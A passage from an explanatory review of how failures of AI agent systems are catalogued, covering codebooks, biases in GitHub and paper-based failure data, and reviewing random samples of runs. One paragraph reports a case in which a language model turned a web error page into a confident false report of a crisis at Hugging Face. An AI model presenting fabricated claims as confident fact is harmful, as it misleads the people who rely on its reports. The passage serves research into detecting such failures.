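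Codebooks written for one system have the same limitation. AdaMAST's codebooks for different domains overlap little. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* reports 13 codes about agents' roles for a system with specialised agents, but none for a simpler system with a solver and a checker.

Developers may therefore have to write some codes from their own traces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early codebook that missed the failures that dominated its project. Public codebooks already covered related categories, so consulting them first would also have helped.

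A sensible compromise is a codebook with broad categories for comparing systems and narrow codes for repairing them. Its developers should report coverage and agreement at both levels. In the study of debates, the annotators' labels overlapped more on the broad categories (a Jaccard index of 0.82) than on the narrow codes (0.73).

### What field data leave out

Users and developers can record only the failures they notice, and they don't report all of those. Failures of outside tools and services make up 26.3% of Li and colleagues' GitHub cases but only 2.8% of their cases from papers. Planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those from papers. A broken service usually produces an error message, while a bad plan may produce only a mediocre result that nobody reports. Researchers may also write more about planning because it interests them. Li and colleagues warn that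 neither source shows how common each failure is in practice. Failure reports also omit successful runs, so they can't provide a failure rate.

Relying on complaints can badly distort comparisons between groups of users. In the follow-up study, 12% of failures were visible among the least skilled users and 59% among the most skilled. A developer who counted only visible failures would find about 3 per 100 conversations for the least skilled users and 38 per 100 for the most skilled, or about 13 times as many. By the study's full count, the most skilled users had less than 3 times as many failures.

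Asking developers about faults can reveal some that their records lack. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, derived 34 types of fault from 385 GitHub cases and asked 145 practitioners about them. Most (83.8%) said that the types covered the faults they had met, though someone who has met few faults can easily find them all on the list. Other respondents named gaps, including semantic failures (roughly, output that is well formed but wrong) and poor coordination between agents. The study examined only closed reports and accepted code changes, which may under-represent such problems.

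Some failures last for weeks because every automatic check passes. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed 22 such failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person looking at the output caught about 70% of them. In one case, a web error page got into the assistant's source material, and the language model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face.

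Wu sorted the incidents into five classes, which did not change when the last nine were added. This is weak evidence of saturation, because even if all nine fitted perfectly, more than a quarter of future incidents could still need a new class. Wu and an AI collaborator did all the sorting, without independent coders. Wu also acknowledges that the study misses failures that stayed hidden, since it could include an incident only after someone had discovered and analysed it.

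Developers can reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of all runs, including those that seemed to succeed. Reviewers need enough time and knowledge to check the answers. Potts and Sudhof found that properly judging one conversation could require extensive research. Reviewers should therefore mark runs they can't judge as "can't tell" instead of counting them as successes.
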